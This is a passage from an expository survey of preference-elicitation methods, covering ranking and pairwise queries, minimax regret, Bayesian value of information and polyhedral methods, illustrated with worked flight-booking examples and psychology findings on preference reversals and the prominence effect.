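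Ranking the attributes is easier still, but it narrows down the weights less. The colleague would put the swing in delay first, duration second and connections third. That order fits his weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but it also fits 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. A program therefore needs a formula to choose the weights. The best known, rank-order centroid, averages all the weights that fit the order, which here gives 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. Riabacke and colleagues object that people often know that some differences in importance are larger than others, which a plain ranking doesn't record.

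### Comparing on one criterion at a time

Some attributes have no natural unit. A passenger can tell that one self-driving car brakes more aggressively than another, but she can't look up a car's aggressiveness as she would a flight's duration. The machine can show her both cars and ask which is less aggressive, then ask separately which is quicker. Each answer helps place the options on one attribute but doesn't constrain the weights, so the machine has to get her trade-offs from another source.

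*Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020) tried this with five programs for driving a simulated car. Fifty online workers compared all ten pairs on five criteria: which was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash. They also said which they preferred overall and rated the importance of each criterion. The average weights ranged only from 0.18 to 0.22. This may be another case of people rating everything as important, but an average can also hide strong, opposite priorities among individuals.

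One program won the overall comparison and came first under all nine sets of weights that the researchers tried. They then replaced the weights with a set of acceptable scores, where a program's score on a criterion is the share of people who prefer that program to a rival. They had chosen two such sets before collecting any data, and for each set they calculated the random mixture of the five programs that came closest to meeting it.

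Of 41 new workers, 66% preferred one of these mixtures to the overall winner, but 71% preferred the overall winner to the other mixture. So the single-criterion answers helped only when the designers had guessed well about which scores were acceptable. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves this choice to the designer and that a bad choice could make a system behave unexpectedly. The evidence for the successful mixture is also fairly weak, because its one-sided p-value is 0.03 with no adjustment for having tried two mixtures.

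### Bits per answer

One way to compare queries is to count the bits of information in each answer. A bit is the information in a yes/no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand, so a choice between two options carries at most 1 bit. If the machine had already assigned a 90% probability to the user picking one of the options, the answer carries only 0.47 bits on average.

An answer that singles out one of n equally likely possibilities carries log₂(n) bits. Five options have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, so a full ranking of five carries up to log₂(120), or about 6.9 bits. Ten options have 3,628,800 orders, so a full ranking carries up to 21.8 bits.

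These are upper limits. A rating from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it could carry 6.7 bits, but if the traveller would say 70 today and 85 tomorrow, most of the apparent precision is noise. This count does not apply to free-text answers, because they have no fixed list of possibilities.

More bits don't always lead to a better decision, because the information may not affect the choice. Suppose the machine asks our traveller to rank five punctual six-hour flights that differ only in class and connections. Her ranking could carry several bits about how she trades class against connections, but none about the weight she gives to delay. A single yes/no answer about delay could settle the choice between flights A and B.

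### Seconds per answer

A ranking also takes longer than a single choice. In *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) timed 408 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, as they dragged New York hotels into order of preference. The workers saw each hotel's average guest rating, its price, and the travel times to Times Square and the nearest airport.

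One group of 202 workers ranked sets of two to ten hotels, and their average time was about 5.33 seconds per hotel in the set. The other 206 always saw ten hotels but had to rank only the best few. Ranking the top k took about 32.25 + 1.38k seconds. Dividing the maximum number of bits by these times gives a rough comparison:

| Query | Seconds | Maximum bits | Bits per 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
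| Choose between two hotels | 10.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Pick the best of ten | 33.6 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Rank five | 26.7 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Rank ten | 53.3 | 21.8 | 4.1 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that people spend most of their time reading the descriptions and forming opinions, so ranking more of the hotels afterwards takes little extra time. Asking for only the best of ten yields little information for the time it takes, because the person reads all ten descriptions but names one hotel.

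They also converted the times into prices. The workers earned 30 cents for an average of 341.5 seconds of work, or \$3.16 an hour. At that rate, choosing between two hotels costs about 0.9 cents, picking the best of ten 2.9 cents, and ranking ten 4.7 cents.

Next, they simulated people answering these three kinds of query and gave a program 90 cents to spend. The program picked the query with the most expected information for each cent spent, and they tested three measures of information. Under one measure, it almost always asked for a full ranking of ten. Under another, it mixed rankings and pairs, with more rankings early on. It rarely asked for the best of ten under any of the three.

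This result depends on the simulated people following the same statistical model regardless of list length. A real person may take less care over the seventh and eighth hotels than over the first two. The timing experiment cannot settle this because it measured how quickly the workers answered, not how well their rankings matched their preferences. The workers also earned the same however carefully they worked, which gave them a reason to hurry.

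### Whether richer answers lead to better choices

Zintgraf and colleagues measured how good an option people ended up with. In their pairwise method, the winner of each comparison is compared with a new option. If the first of five flights keeps winning, the answers show that it beats the other four but not how those four compare. In their ranking method, the person inserts each new option into her existing list, so her answers give the whole order. They also tried a clustering method, in which she picks the best option and sorts the others into groups.

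The first tests used simulated users with randomly generated preferences over five attributes. After the same number of queries, ranking and clustering both found better options than pairwise choice, especially when the answers contained a lot of random error. But comparing the methods by number of queries favours ranking and clustering, since each of their queries can take longer to answer than a pairwise choice.

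They then recruited 50 people on Mechanical Turk and gave them one minute with each method. The options were 50 job offers, described by salary, days working from home and length of probation. On average, people answered 15 pairwise queries in the minute, but only 8 to 10 ranking or clustering queries. All the methods led to jobs of about the same quality, so the extra information in each ranking or clustering answer roughly made up for the slower pace.

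The participants' opinions were less even. They most often named ranking as the method they would want in a real decision tool, although slightly more complained about the effort. They liked clustering least, which surprised the researchers. They most often felt that the program understood them when they made pairwise choices. However, they were all following a written description of someone else's priorities, so the experiment shows how well people can apply known preferences with each method, but not how well they can work out their own.

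In a smaller trial with real preferences, two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam each looked for the best of 75 Pareto-optimal settings for the traffic signals in a busy area, with 11 attributes covering delays and queues. The experts answered 22 and 20 pairwise queries before they were satisfied, but only 8 and 12 ranking queries. Both preferred ranking, and they arrived at the same setting with it but at different settings with pairwise choice. Each expert spent longer on whichever method came first, so two people are too few to show which is faster.

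Netzer and Srinivasan also asked for a ranking, but of attributes instead of options. They wanted to learn people's preferences among digital cameras with 12 attributes, from price to battery life. In their method, adaptive self-explication, a person first rates the levels of each attribute, then ranks the attributes by how much she values going from the worst level to the best. She then sees two attributes at a time and divides 100 points between these improvements. A split of 75 to 25 means that one attribute's weight is three times the other's. The program fits the weights to these ratios and uses the ranking to estimate weights for the attributes it has not asked about.

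One respondent ranked resolution first, price third and battery life sixth. Her early answers gave resolution a weight of 21.4 out of 100 and battery life 8.5. Interpolating by rank along a straight line between those two weights put price at about three quarters of the weight of resolution. Two more questions showed that price had only about half the weight of resolution, which could not have been learned from the ranking alone.

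The researchers compared their method with two established ones, adaptive conjoint analysis and the fast polyhedral method. In both, people rate the importance of each attribute and then make 21 comparisons between partly described cameras. To test the results, all 151 participants also ranked two sets of four complete cameras. The new method predicted the favourite in 61% of the sets, against 40% for adaptive conjoint analysis, 44% for the polyhedral method and 25% for guessing. The new method took about 15 minutes, nearly the same as adaptive conjoint analysis, while the polyhedral method took almost 22, probably because of slow software.

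The importance ratings alone predicted 45% of the favourites, so the extra comparisons in the two older methods had no detectable benefit. A ranking of the attributes and a single division of points predicted 52%. The new method's advantage was smaller in a second study, with 14 attributes of laptops, where it predicted 54% and adaptive conjoint analysis predicted 46%. A fixed set of 21 divisions of points, with no ranking beforehand, also predicted 46%. So the improvement comes partly from the ranking and the choice of which pairs to ask about, not only from the format of the question.

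In the camera study, accuracy reached 61% after the first five point divisions, peaked at 64% after 13, and fell back to 61% when the researchers used all the answers, up to 21 per person. They suggest that people were getting tired, but the drop was only 4 of the 104 predictions, so it could be chance.

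## Choosing the next question and deciding when to stop

Netzer and Srinivasan's method was accurate partly because of how it selected the next attributes to ask about. A machine can be selective about its questions because it needs only enough information about someone's utility function to pick a good option from the ones available. It should stop asking when another answer would improve the pick too little to justify the time and effort of answering.

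Braziunas and Boutilier's survey gives an example with two flights. Suppose the user's answers show that a morning flight is worth between 800 and 1,000 dollars to her, and an evening flight between 980 and 1,200. The machine should book the evening flight, since she loses at most 20 dollars if the morning flight turns out to be worth 1,000 dollars and the evening flight 980. No further question about these flights can gain her more than that, so a question that costs her more than 20 dollars in time and annoyance is not worth asking.

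Few questions would cost the user 20 dollars or gain her that much. If all values within each range are equally likely and the two values are independent, the morning flight is better in only one case in 220, and booking the evening flight loses her about 3 cents on average. A ten-second question costs her about 8 cents if she values her time at 30 dollars an hour. A machine that minimizes the worst-case loss would therefore keep asking, while one that minimizes the average loss would stop.

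### Ruling out options first

A machine can often shorten the list of options before it asks about any trade-off. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 1997) gives the example of someone in Wisconsin who wants a warm winter holiday with good diving, a short journey and a low price. These wishes are easy to state, and the machine can use them to eliminate every holiday that another one beats on all four. The person may then be happy to choose from what is left.

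If too many options remain, the program asks for one trade-off, such as how much punctuality matters compared with speed. It uses the answer to merge those two attributes into one, then looks again for options that another option beats on every attribute. Suppose one flight scores 0.8 for speed, 0.3 for punctuality and 0.5 for comfort, and another scores 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6. Neither scores higher on all three. If the traveller says that punctuality has twice the weight of speed, the merged scores are 0.8 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.4 and 0.4 + 2 × 0.7 = 1.8. The slower flight now scores higher on both the merged attribute and comfort, so the program can drop the faster one without asking how much comfort matters.

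Ha and Haddawy decide which trade-off to ask about by measuring how similarly each pair of attributes ranks the remaining options, and using this to predict which answer would eliminate the most. The user ends the process by saying the current list is acceptable.

Dropping options in this way can go wrong when outcomes are uncertain. In Ha and Haddawy's counterexample, utility is the product of the scores on two attributes. The first plan has an even chance of scoring 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5 on each attribute. The second plan gives each of those results a quarter of the time and scores 1/3 on both attributes the other half, so it averages about 0.42 on each. The second plan would be dropped for its lower averages, but its average utility is 1/18, while the first plan's is 0 because one of its attributes always scores zero. Ha and Haddawy prove that the shortcut is safe if utility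 is additive, or if it is multilinear and the attributes vary independently of each other within each plan.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing when the machine knows which weights are possible but not how likely each one is. It picks the option that would cause the least regret in the worst case. As a method of elicitation, it works as follows:

1. Keep the set of all weights that fit the answers so far.
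2. For each option, find the largest regret it could cause, checking every rival option and every set of weights still possible.
3. Provisionally choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.
4. If that regret is acceptable, or another question would cost too much, stop and recommend the option.
5. Otherwise, ask the person to compare it with the rival that causes its largest regret. Remove the weights that contradict the answer and go back to step 2.

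Suppose a traveller has three flights left to choose from, which differ only in speed and punctuality. Speed has weight w and punctuality has weight 1 − w, where w can be anything from 0 to 1.

| Flight | Speed | Punctuality | Utility | Largest regret at the start | Largest regret after she prefers balanced to fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 | w | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
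| Punctual | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | 1 | 0.2 |

The program starts with the balanced flight as its provisional choice. That flight's regret reaches 0.4 if the traveller cares only about speed or only about punctuality, so the fast and punctual flights are equally good candidates to compare with it. The program asks her to choose between the fast and balanced flights. If she chooses the fast one, w is above 0.6, so the fast flight is best for every remaining weight and the program stops.

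If she says balanced, w is below 0.6. The punctual flight now has the smallest maximum regret, because it is never more than 0.2 worse than another flight, and it is that much worse only when w is close to 0.6. The program asks, "Balanced or punctual?" If she picks the punctual flight, w is below 0.4, and if she picks the balanced one, w is between 0.4 and 0.6. Either way, her pick is the best flight for every remaining weight, so the program can stop without narrowing w further.

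The fast flight can also cause a regret of 0.2 at this point. If the program had asked "Fast or punctual?" instead, the answer would have shown only whether w was above or below 0.5. If she had picked the punctual flight, a possible regret of 0.1 would have remained. A program therefore needs a sensible way to break ties.

The same approach works for questions about a single number, such as the value of a two-hour delay. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, the program scores such a question by multiplying half the width of the number's possible range by how strongly the number affects the gap between the provisional choice and its rival. The score is zero if the number affects both options equally. This avoids the long interview about cabin class, since the program would never ask about class if both competing flights were in economy.

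### Expected value of information

Minimax regret gives an unlikely weight as much influence as a likely one. The Bayesian alternative gives each possible weight a probability, and updates the probabilities after each answer. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) applied this to utility elicitation in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, with questions about gambles. The steps are:

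1. Start with a probability distribution over the weights, called the prior.
2. Find the option with the highest average utility.
3. For each possible question, work out which option would be best after each answer and what its average utility would be. Average these figures according to how likely each answer is. The increase over step 2 is the question's expected value of information.
4. If no question has an expected value above its cost, stop and recommend the option from step 2.
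5. Otherwise, ask the question with the largest expected value minus cost, update the probabilities and go back to step 2.

Suppose that every value of w from 0 to 1 is equally likely for the traveller with three flights. The fast and punctual flights then have an average utility of 0.5 each, and the balanced flight has the highest average, 0.60. To compare the two methods, let the program start with the same question, "Fast or balanced?"

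There is a 40% chance that she says fast. In that case w lies between 0.6 and 1, and the fast flight has an average utility of 0.8. There is a 60% chance that she says balanced. In that case w lies between 0 and 0.6, and the punctual flight is best with an average of 0.7. The average over both answers is:

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.74

The question raises her expected utility from 0.60 to 0.74, so it is worth asking if it costs less than 0.14.

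Suppose each question lowers utility by 0.05 and she says "balanced." The program can now book the punctual flight, with an average utility of 0.70, or ask, "Balanced or punctual?" There is a two-thirds chance that she would choose the punctual flight, which would then average 0.8, and a one-third chance that she would choose the balanced one, which is always worth 0.6. Asking would therefore raise the average from 0.70 to about 0.73. This gain is smaller than 0.05, so the program stops asking and books the punctual flight.

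The minimax regret program would have asked the extra question unless it was set to allow a regret of 0.2. The Bayesian program recommends the punctual flight without asking, even though that flight will be wrong a third of the time, because the loss in those cases averages only 0.1 and asking would impose a loss of 0.05 on every user.

This trade-off is worthwhile only if the prior is accurate. Suppose most travellers who use the site actually have a w between 0.4 and 0.6. They would all say they prefer the balanced flight to the fast one, and the program would book the punctual flight for all of them, although the balanced one suits them better. A designer can base the prior on other people's preferences, but minimax regret does not need a prior.

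*Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard, 2020) combines the two methods. The program keeps a probability distribution over the weights and uses it to calculate the average utility lost by choosing each option instead of each rival, counting the loss as zero when the chosen option is better. It provisionally picks the option whose largest average loss is smallest, then asks the person to compare that option with the rival against which its loss is largest.

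At the start of the three-flight example, this worst average loss is 0.08 for the balanced flight and 0.25 for each of the others. After she says she prefers balanced to fast, the punctual flight becomes the provisional choice. Its average loss is 0.03 against the balanced flight and 0.02 against the fast one, so the program asks "Balanced or punctual?" without breaking a tie.

### Cutting down the set of possible weights

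Polyhedral methods come from market research, where companies want to know how customers value a product's features. These methods try to find the weight a customer gives each attribute. With three attributes whose weights are positive and add up to 1, the possible combinations of weights form a triangle. When the customer chooses between two products, the method divides the triangle with a straight line and rules out the weights on the side that conflicts with the choice. With more attributes, the triangle becomes a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, and each answer cuts off a piece.

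Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, describe the best-known version, which Toubia and colleagues published in 2004:

1. Find a central point of the region of possible weights.
2. Fit an ellipsoid around the region and find its longest axis, the direction in which the weights are most uncertain.
3. Design one product that would appeal to a person whose weights lie at one end of this axis and another for a person at the other end. Make the two about equally attractive to someone at the centre.
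4. Ask which product the person prefers, and remove the part of the region that contradicts the answer.
5. Stop when the region is small enough, or go back to step 1.

Each answer removes roughly half of the region. Wei and colleagues say that the method works very well in practice, but point out that two successive cuts can be almost parallel. The region can lose half its volume each time and still remain long and thin, so there is no guarantee of how quickly the largest possible error in the weights will fall.

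Wei and colleagues' own method chooses the cuts first and then designs the products. With N attributes, each round finds the smallest ball that contains the region and makes N − 1 cuts through its centre, all at right angles to each other. Each cut takes one question. After each round, the ball's radius is at most √(1 − 1/(N − 1)) times its previous size. For three attributes, two questions therefore reduce the radius to 71% or less. They admit that each of their cuts may achieve less on average than a cut in the older method.

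In one example, they simulate a person whose weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. In the first question, she chooses between a product that scores 0, 0.7 and 0.08 on the three attributes and one that scores 0.7, 0 and 0. By her weights, the first is worth 0.374 and the second 0.14. Neither product is probably on sale. Wei and colleagues note that products with many zero scores make the arithmetic easier but can be hard for a customer to compare because they have little in common.

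Finding the weights can take more questions than choosing an option. In the three-flight example, the region is the range from 0 to 1, and a polyhedral program would keep cutting it in half. If the traveller's w is 0.45, the first three answers narrow the range to 0 to 0.5, then 0.25 to 0.5, then 0.375 to 0.5. The balanced flight is best for every remaining weight only after the fourth answer, whereas a program using minimax regret needed two questions. A polyhedral program that stopped only when the range was narrower than 0.01 would ask seven.

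The additional questions are useful if the machine will have to choose again from a different set of options, or if the options don't exist yet. For example, a company designing a headset wants to know how much customers would pay for longer battery life in any headset it might make, but someone booking a single flight doesn't need the additional questions.

### How many questions the methods need

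A test of the minimax regret program used a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 61 billion possible configurations. A complete utility function for this problem has 378 numbers. Averaged over 20 simulated users, the maximum regret of the recommended car fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, most of them yes/no questions about a few attributes at a time. The program took about a second to update its recommendation after each answer.

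In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, all but one of the versions of the program that never asked about a complete car achieved this. The exception relied on comparisons. It did well for about ten questions and then fell behind, because a comparison shows which of two things is better but not by how much. Only the versions that also asked about complete cars reduced the regret to zero. A designer could therefore start with easy comparisons, move on to gambles over a few attributes, and ask about complete cars only if the user needs a very strict guarantee.

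Bourdache and colleagues limited their program to 15 questions. In their main test, it had to choose from 100 items under a weight limit, with five objectives. About 2⁹⁹ selections were permissible, and several million of them were Pareto-optimal. When the simulated people made no mistakes, the final recommendation averaged at least 98% of the best achievable utility. However, each simulated person cared about only one of the five objectives. Bourdache and colleagues chose such people because the program's first recommendation suits them worst, but most real people care about several objectives.

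*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao et al., 2023) gives a method that finds a nearly optimal policy by asking the person to compare policies. Doubling the number of objectives a little more than doubles the number of comparisons needed.

The guarantee for finding the weights themselves is less favourable. Wei and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of questions their method needs. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, and any weights still possible must be within 0.05 of the true ones, the limit is 54 questions for four attributes and 558 for ten. It grows roughly with the square of the number of attributes, because each round has more questions and shrinks the ball by a smaller proportion.

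These are worst-case figures, and the method may need far fewer questions in practice. Wei and colleagues also tried it on 100 simulated headset customers, with four attributes and a limit of 30 questions. They report that it generally reduced the uncertainty more steadily than the 2004 method.

All these tests used simulated people, who never get tired or leave. In Netzer and Srinivasan's camera study, which used real people, asking 21 adaptive questions instead of five had no detectable benefit. The simulations therefore show how much a program could learn from a given number of answers, but not how many questions it should ask a real person.

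### What wrong answers do

Minimax regret, as described above, treats every answer as correct. Suppose the traveller's w is 0.65, so the fast flight is worth 0.65 to her and the balanced flight 0.60. She finds them hard to tell apart and picks the balanced one by mistake. The program then rules out every w above 0.6, including the true one. She answers the next question correctly, preferring balanced to punctual, and the program books the balanced flight. It calculates a maximum regret of zero, but her actual regret is 0.05.

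That loss is small because she valued the two flights almost equally. If her w were 0.9 and she clicked the wrong button, she would lose 0.3. Later questions would not reveal the mistake in either case, because the program has stopped considering the fast flight.

Polyhedral methods have the same weakness, since a wrong answer removes the part of the region that contains the true weights. Wei and colleagues' guarantee depends on their explicit assumption that people make no errors, which becomes less realistic as the method progresses. Each question compares two products that someone with weights at the centre of the region would find equally good. As the centre moves closer to the person's true weights, the person tends to find the two products closer in value and is more likely to choose wrongly. The program can make the choice easier by widening the differences between the products without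 changing the cut, but only within the range of levels that the attributes can take.

Wei and colleagues describe two polyhedral methods that are more tolerant of wrong answers. Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) allow a limited number of earlier answers to be wrong, and Sauré and Vielma (2019) replace the hard-edged region with a probability distribution.

A Bayesian program can allow for mistaken answers. Suppose it assumes that the traveller answers wrongly 20% of the time, whatever the question. When she says she prefers balanced to fast, the probability that w is above 0.6 falls from 40% to 14% instead of to zero, so later answers can raise it again.

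But an answer that might be wrong is also worth less. With a 20% error rate, the expected value of "Fast or balanced?" falls from 0.14 to about 0.04. That is less than the 0.05 needed to justify asking, so the program would not ask it. "Fast or punctual?" would be worth exactly 0.05 and only break even, so the program might as well book the balanced flight without asking anything.

Bourdache and colleagues tested how much this tolerance matters. They added random errors to the simulated answers in the selection problem and compared their Bayesian program with one that minimizes maximum regret and treats every answer as correct. With 24% of the answers wrong, the regret-based method asked fewer questions, but its recommendation never exceeded 94% of the best achievable utility in 50 trials, and in three quarters of them it reached 90% or less. From the sixth question on, the Bayesian program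 reached at least 95% in three quarters of the trials.

The comparison favours the Bayesian program because the simulated errors followed the statistical model the program assumed. Real mistakes may follow a different pattern. If someone consistently overstates how much she cares about punctuality, for example, more questions of the same kind will make the program more confident in the wrong weights.

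### Looking only one question ahead

The Bayesian procedure above selects each question as if it were the last before choosing an option, so it can ask the wrong question first. In the three-flight example with error-free answers, it would start with "Fast or punctual?" because that question raises the expected utility to 0.75, compared with 0.74 for "Fast or balanced?".

If questions take little effort to answer, it is better to start with "Fast or balanced?". There is a 40% chance that the answer settles the choice, and otherwise one more question settles it. This takes 1.6 questions on average and raises the expected utility to 0.76, the highest possible. The procedure that looks one question ahead starts with "Fast or punctual?" and always needs two questions to reach the same expected utility. If each question reduces utility by 0.01, planning further ahead gives a net utility of 0.744,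 compared with 0.740 for that procedure.

The difference is tiny here, but looking only one question ahead can also make a program stop much too early. Suppose it is about to book an ordinary flight with a utility of 0.6. Another flight, with a day-long stop in Lisbon, has a utility of 1 for a traveller who likes both long stops and Lisbon, and 0 for anyone else. The program assigns a 50% chance that the traveller likes long stops and, independently, a 50% chance that she likes Lisbon, so the Lisbon flight has an average utility of 0.25. If she says that she likes either one, the average rises to 0.5, which is still below 0.6. Neither question can change the booking by itself, so the program gives each a value of zero and stops.

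Together, the two questions are worth asking. She has a 25% chance of saying yes to both and gaining 0.4, so the average gain is 0.1. The program needs to ask the second question only if she says yes to the first, so it asks 1.5 questions on average. Each question subtracts 0.05, so asking them subtracts 0.075 on average and leaves a net gain of 0.025.

A program could avoid this mistake by planning the whole interview in advance, and Boutilier formulated elicitation as such a planning problem in 2002. The number of possible plans makes this difficult. Ten options form 45 pairs, so there are more than 184 million sequences of five comparisons, even before accounting for how each answer should affect the next question.

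Even looking one question ahead can take too long when there are many options, because the program has to evaluate every pair. Bourdache and colleagues avoid this by comparing only the provisional choice with its strongest rival, which kept the wait between questions to about four seconds in the selection problem. They also describe a method by Vendrov and colleagues for catalogues of up to hundreds of thousands of items. It searches for the pair of imaginary items, with continuously variable attributes, that would make the most valuable question, then replaces them with similar items from the catalogue.

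## How people answer, and how the question changes the answer

The methods for choosing questions treat each answer as a measurement of a utility function that the person already has, perhaps with some random error. But some of the error depends systematically on the form of the question. A machine that asks our traveller to choose between flights could end up with different weights from one that asks her to price them, even if she answers carefully both times.

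### Reading a preference or making one

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) starts from three views of preference that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler set out in 1990. A preference could exist before anyone measures it, like body temperature. It could be something people simply know, like the multiplication table. Or people could construct it only when asked, so the question can shape it. Slovic thinks the experiments often support the last view.

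He limits the claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Someone who orders the same coffee every morning probably has a ready answer, but a traveller who has never had to put a value on punctuality must work it out on the spot. She may start from a number in the question and adjust it, go by the attribute that seems most important, or ignore what the options have in common.

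If preferences existed before the question, equivalent ways of measuring them should give the same result, just as a pan balance and a sliding scale both show which of two stones is heavier. Psychologists call this procedure invariance. Every method of fitting weights to answers relies on it, because without it there is no single utility function to infer from the answers.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

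In an experiment published in 1973, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered pairs of bets to players at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. In one pair, with chips worth 25 cents each, the bets were:

- **Safe bet:** 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and 1 in 12 of losing 24
- **Long shot:** 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and 10 in 12 of losing 5

Both bets gain nine chips on average. Each player chose one, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. The players chose the two bets about equally often, but they put the higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the safe bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. This is called a preference reversal, because the same player favors one bet when choosing and the other when setting prices.

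Someone who sticks to such answers can lose money without ever playing a bet. Suppose a player prefers the safe bet but prices it at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. An experimenter can sell him the long shot for 12 chips, let him swap it for the safe bet, and then buy the safe bet back for 8. The player has lost 4 chips, and the experimenter can repeat the same trades.

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed 13 possible objections, including that people might behave oddly in front of psychologists, and designed their experiments to address them, but the reversals persisted. Another economist, Reilly, put the money on a desk in front of participants and raised the possible losses. This made reversals somewhat rarer but did not eliminate them.

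In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman worked out what causes the reversals. They offered each person a sure payment between the two prices that person had set, such as 10 chips for the player above. If he preferred 10 chips to the long shot, he had overpriced it by asking for 12. Only 10% of the reversals came from circular choices, where someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The rest arose because people priced the bets inconsistently with their choices, and overpricing the long shot was by far the largest source.

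Their explanation is that an attribute counts for more when it is on the same scale as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so someone pricing a bet focuses more on the size of the prize than someone choosing between bets does. As this predicts, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were non-cash, such as a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass. Schkade and Johnson (1989) recorded how long people looked at each part of a bet on a screen. Those who reversed their preferences spent a larger share of the time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing.

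The same reversal occurs without gambling. When offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of participants chose the earlier payment. But when asked for the smallest immediate payment they would accept in exchange for each, 75% named a higher amount for the later one.

In *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky found a similar effect in a task that did not involve preferences. They asked 77 students to predict the market value of 12 companies from each company's market value in dollars the previous year and its rank by profit. Half predicted a dollar figure and half predicted a rank. The earlier dollar value had a relative weight of 0.64 in the dollar predictions and 0.32 in the rank predictions.

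The effect was much weaker when people didn't have to produce a number. In a later experiment, students saw pairs of people, one with a better grade in one course and the other with a better class rank in another, and picked who would do better in history. The person with the better grade got 56% of the picks when the question was about the history grade, and 49% when it was about the history rank. This suggests that a booking site that asks "How much would you pay for this flight?" would exaggerate the importance of attributes measured in dollars, such as baggage fees, more than one that asks people to choose between flights.

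### The most important attribute counts for more in a choice

Asking people to choose between options distorts their answers in its own way. Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic (1988) described to participants two road safety programs for a country where about 600 people die in traffic accidents each year.

| Program | Expected casualties per year | Cost per year | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
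| X | 500 | \$55 million | 67% |
| Y | 570 | \$12 million | 33% |

In a task called matching, other participants saw the same table with one of the four numbers missing and filled in the value that would make the programs equally attractive. Someone who wrote 40 million dollars as the cost of program X implied that Y is better, since X actually costs 55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of the matching answers favoured X.

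Program X prevents 70 more casualties than the alternative for an extra 43 million dollars, or about 614,000 dollars each. Two thirds of the people asked to choose between the programs accepted that price, while nearly everyone asked to fill in a number, a task called matching, set a lower price. This illustrates the prominence effect, in which people give the most important attribute more weight when choosing than when matching. The proposed explanation is that "it saves more lives" is an easy rule to apply and a good reason to give others, whereas filling in a number forces people to work out a trade-off.

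Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, tested more kinds of question. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more when they made choices or judged how strongly they preferred one option than when they matched options or gave money values. Rating scales fell in between. The most important attribute therefore seems to have more influence when a question calls for a judgement than when it calls for a calculation.

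The road safety experiment compared different groups of people. In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) instead asked each person both kinds of question. They registered their design and main analysis in advance. In one scenario, about 1,000 cancer patients need treatment. One treatment costs a million Swedish kronor per patient and kills 1% of them, while the other kills nobody. Participants wrote down how much the safer treatment would have to cost for the two to be equally attractive. Later in the survey, they chose between the treatments at exactly that cost.

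People who are indifferent should choose each treatment about half the time, but 90% of the Swedish public chose the safer one, as did 94% in a second scenario, where the risk was paralysis. Among experts on setting priorities in health care, 81% and 86% did. Experience with such decisions may therefore reduce the effect but doesn't remove it.

These percentages exclude everyone who had priced the safer treatment no higher than the risky one. In the cancer scenario, that was nearly half of the public; only 660 of 1,217 people gave a usable answer. Matching may be too hard for many untrained users. The result also doesn't show whether the mistake was in the prices people gave or in their choices. If people tend to write down too low a cost, the safer treatment is the better option at that price, and their choices may be closer to what they want.

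The two effects can pull the same person in opposite directions. When Irwin and colleagues (1993) asked people about cleaner air and a better computer, 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher money value on the computer. People have a nobler reason to choose clean air, but they are used to seeing computers with a price.

Some effects in this literature are less robust. In 1993, Eldar Shafir reported that when one option had more good features and more bad features than the other, people asked which to choose and people asked which to reject could both pick it. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated his eight problems with 1,026 people and found no consistent support. Two problems showed a similar effect and two showed the opposite. The difference between choosing and matching has persisted despite determined attempts to eliminate it, so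 designers have more reason to worry about it than about every reported effect of wording.

### Weights that follow the list and ignore the range

Another distortion, splitting bias, affects the weights directly. If a designer divides an attribute into two, people tend to give the two parts more total weight than they gave the whole. A likely reason is that people start by weighting everything on the list fairly evenly and then don't adjust enough.

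In the flight example, this bias could erase flight B's lead just because the site lists duration as two attributes. Our traveller's weights correspond to 10 points for class, 20 for connections, 20 for duration and 50 for delay, and flight B beats flight A by 0.70 to 0.60. Suppose the site replaces duration with "time in the air" and "time waiting between flights", and that flight A is at the best level of both while B is halfway. The two parts should share duration's 20 points. If she gives 20 to each, which is an extreme case of the bias, the total rises to 120 and the combined weight of duration rises from 0.20 to 0.33. Both flights then score 0.67.

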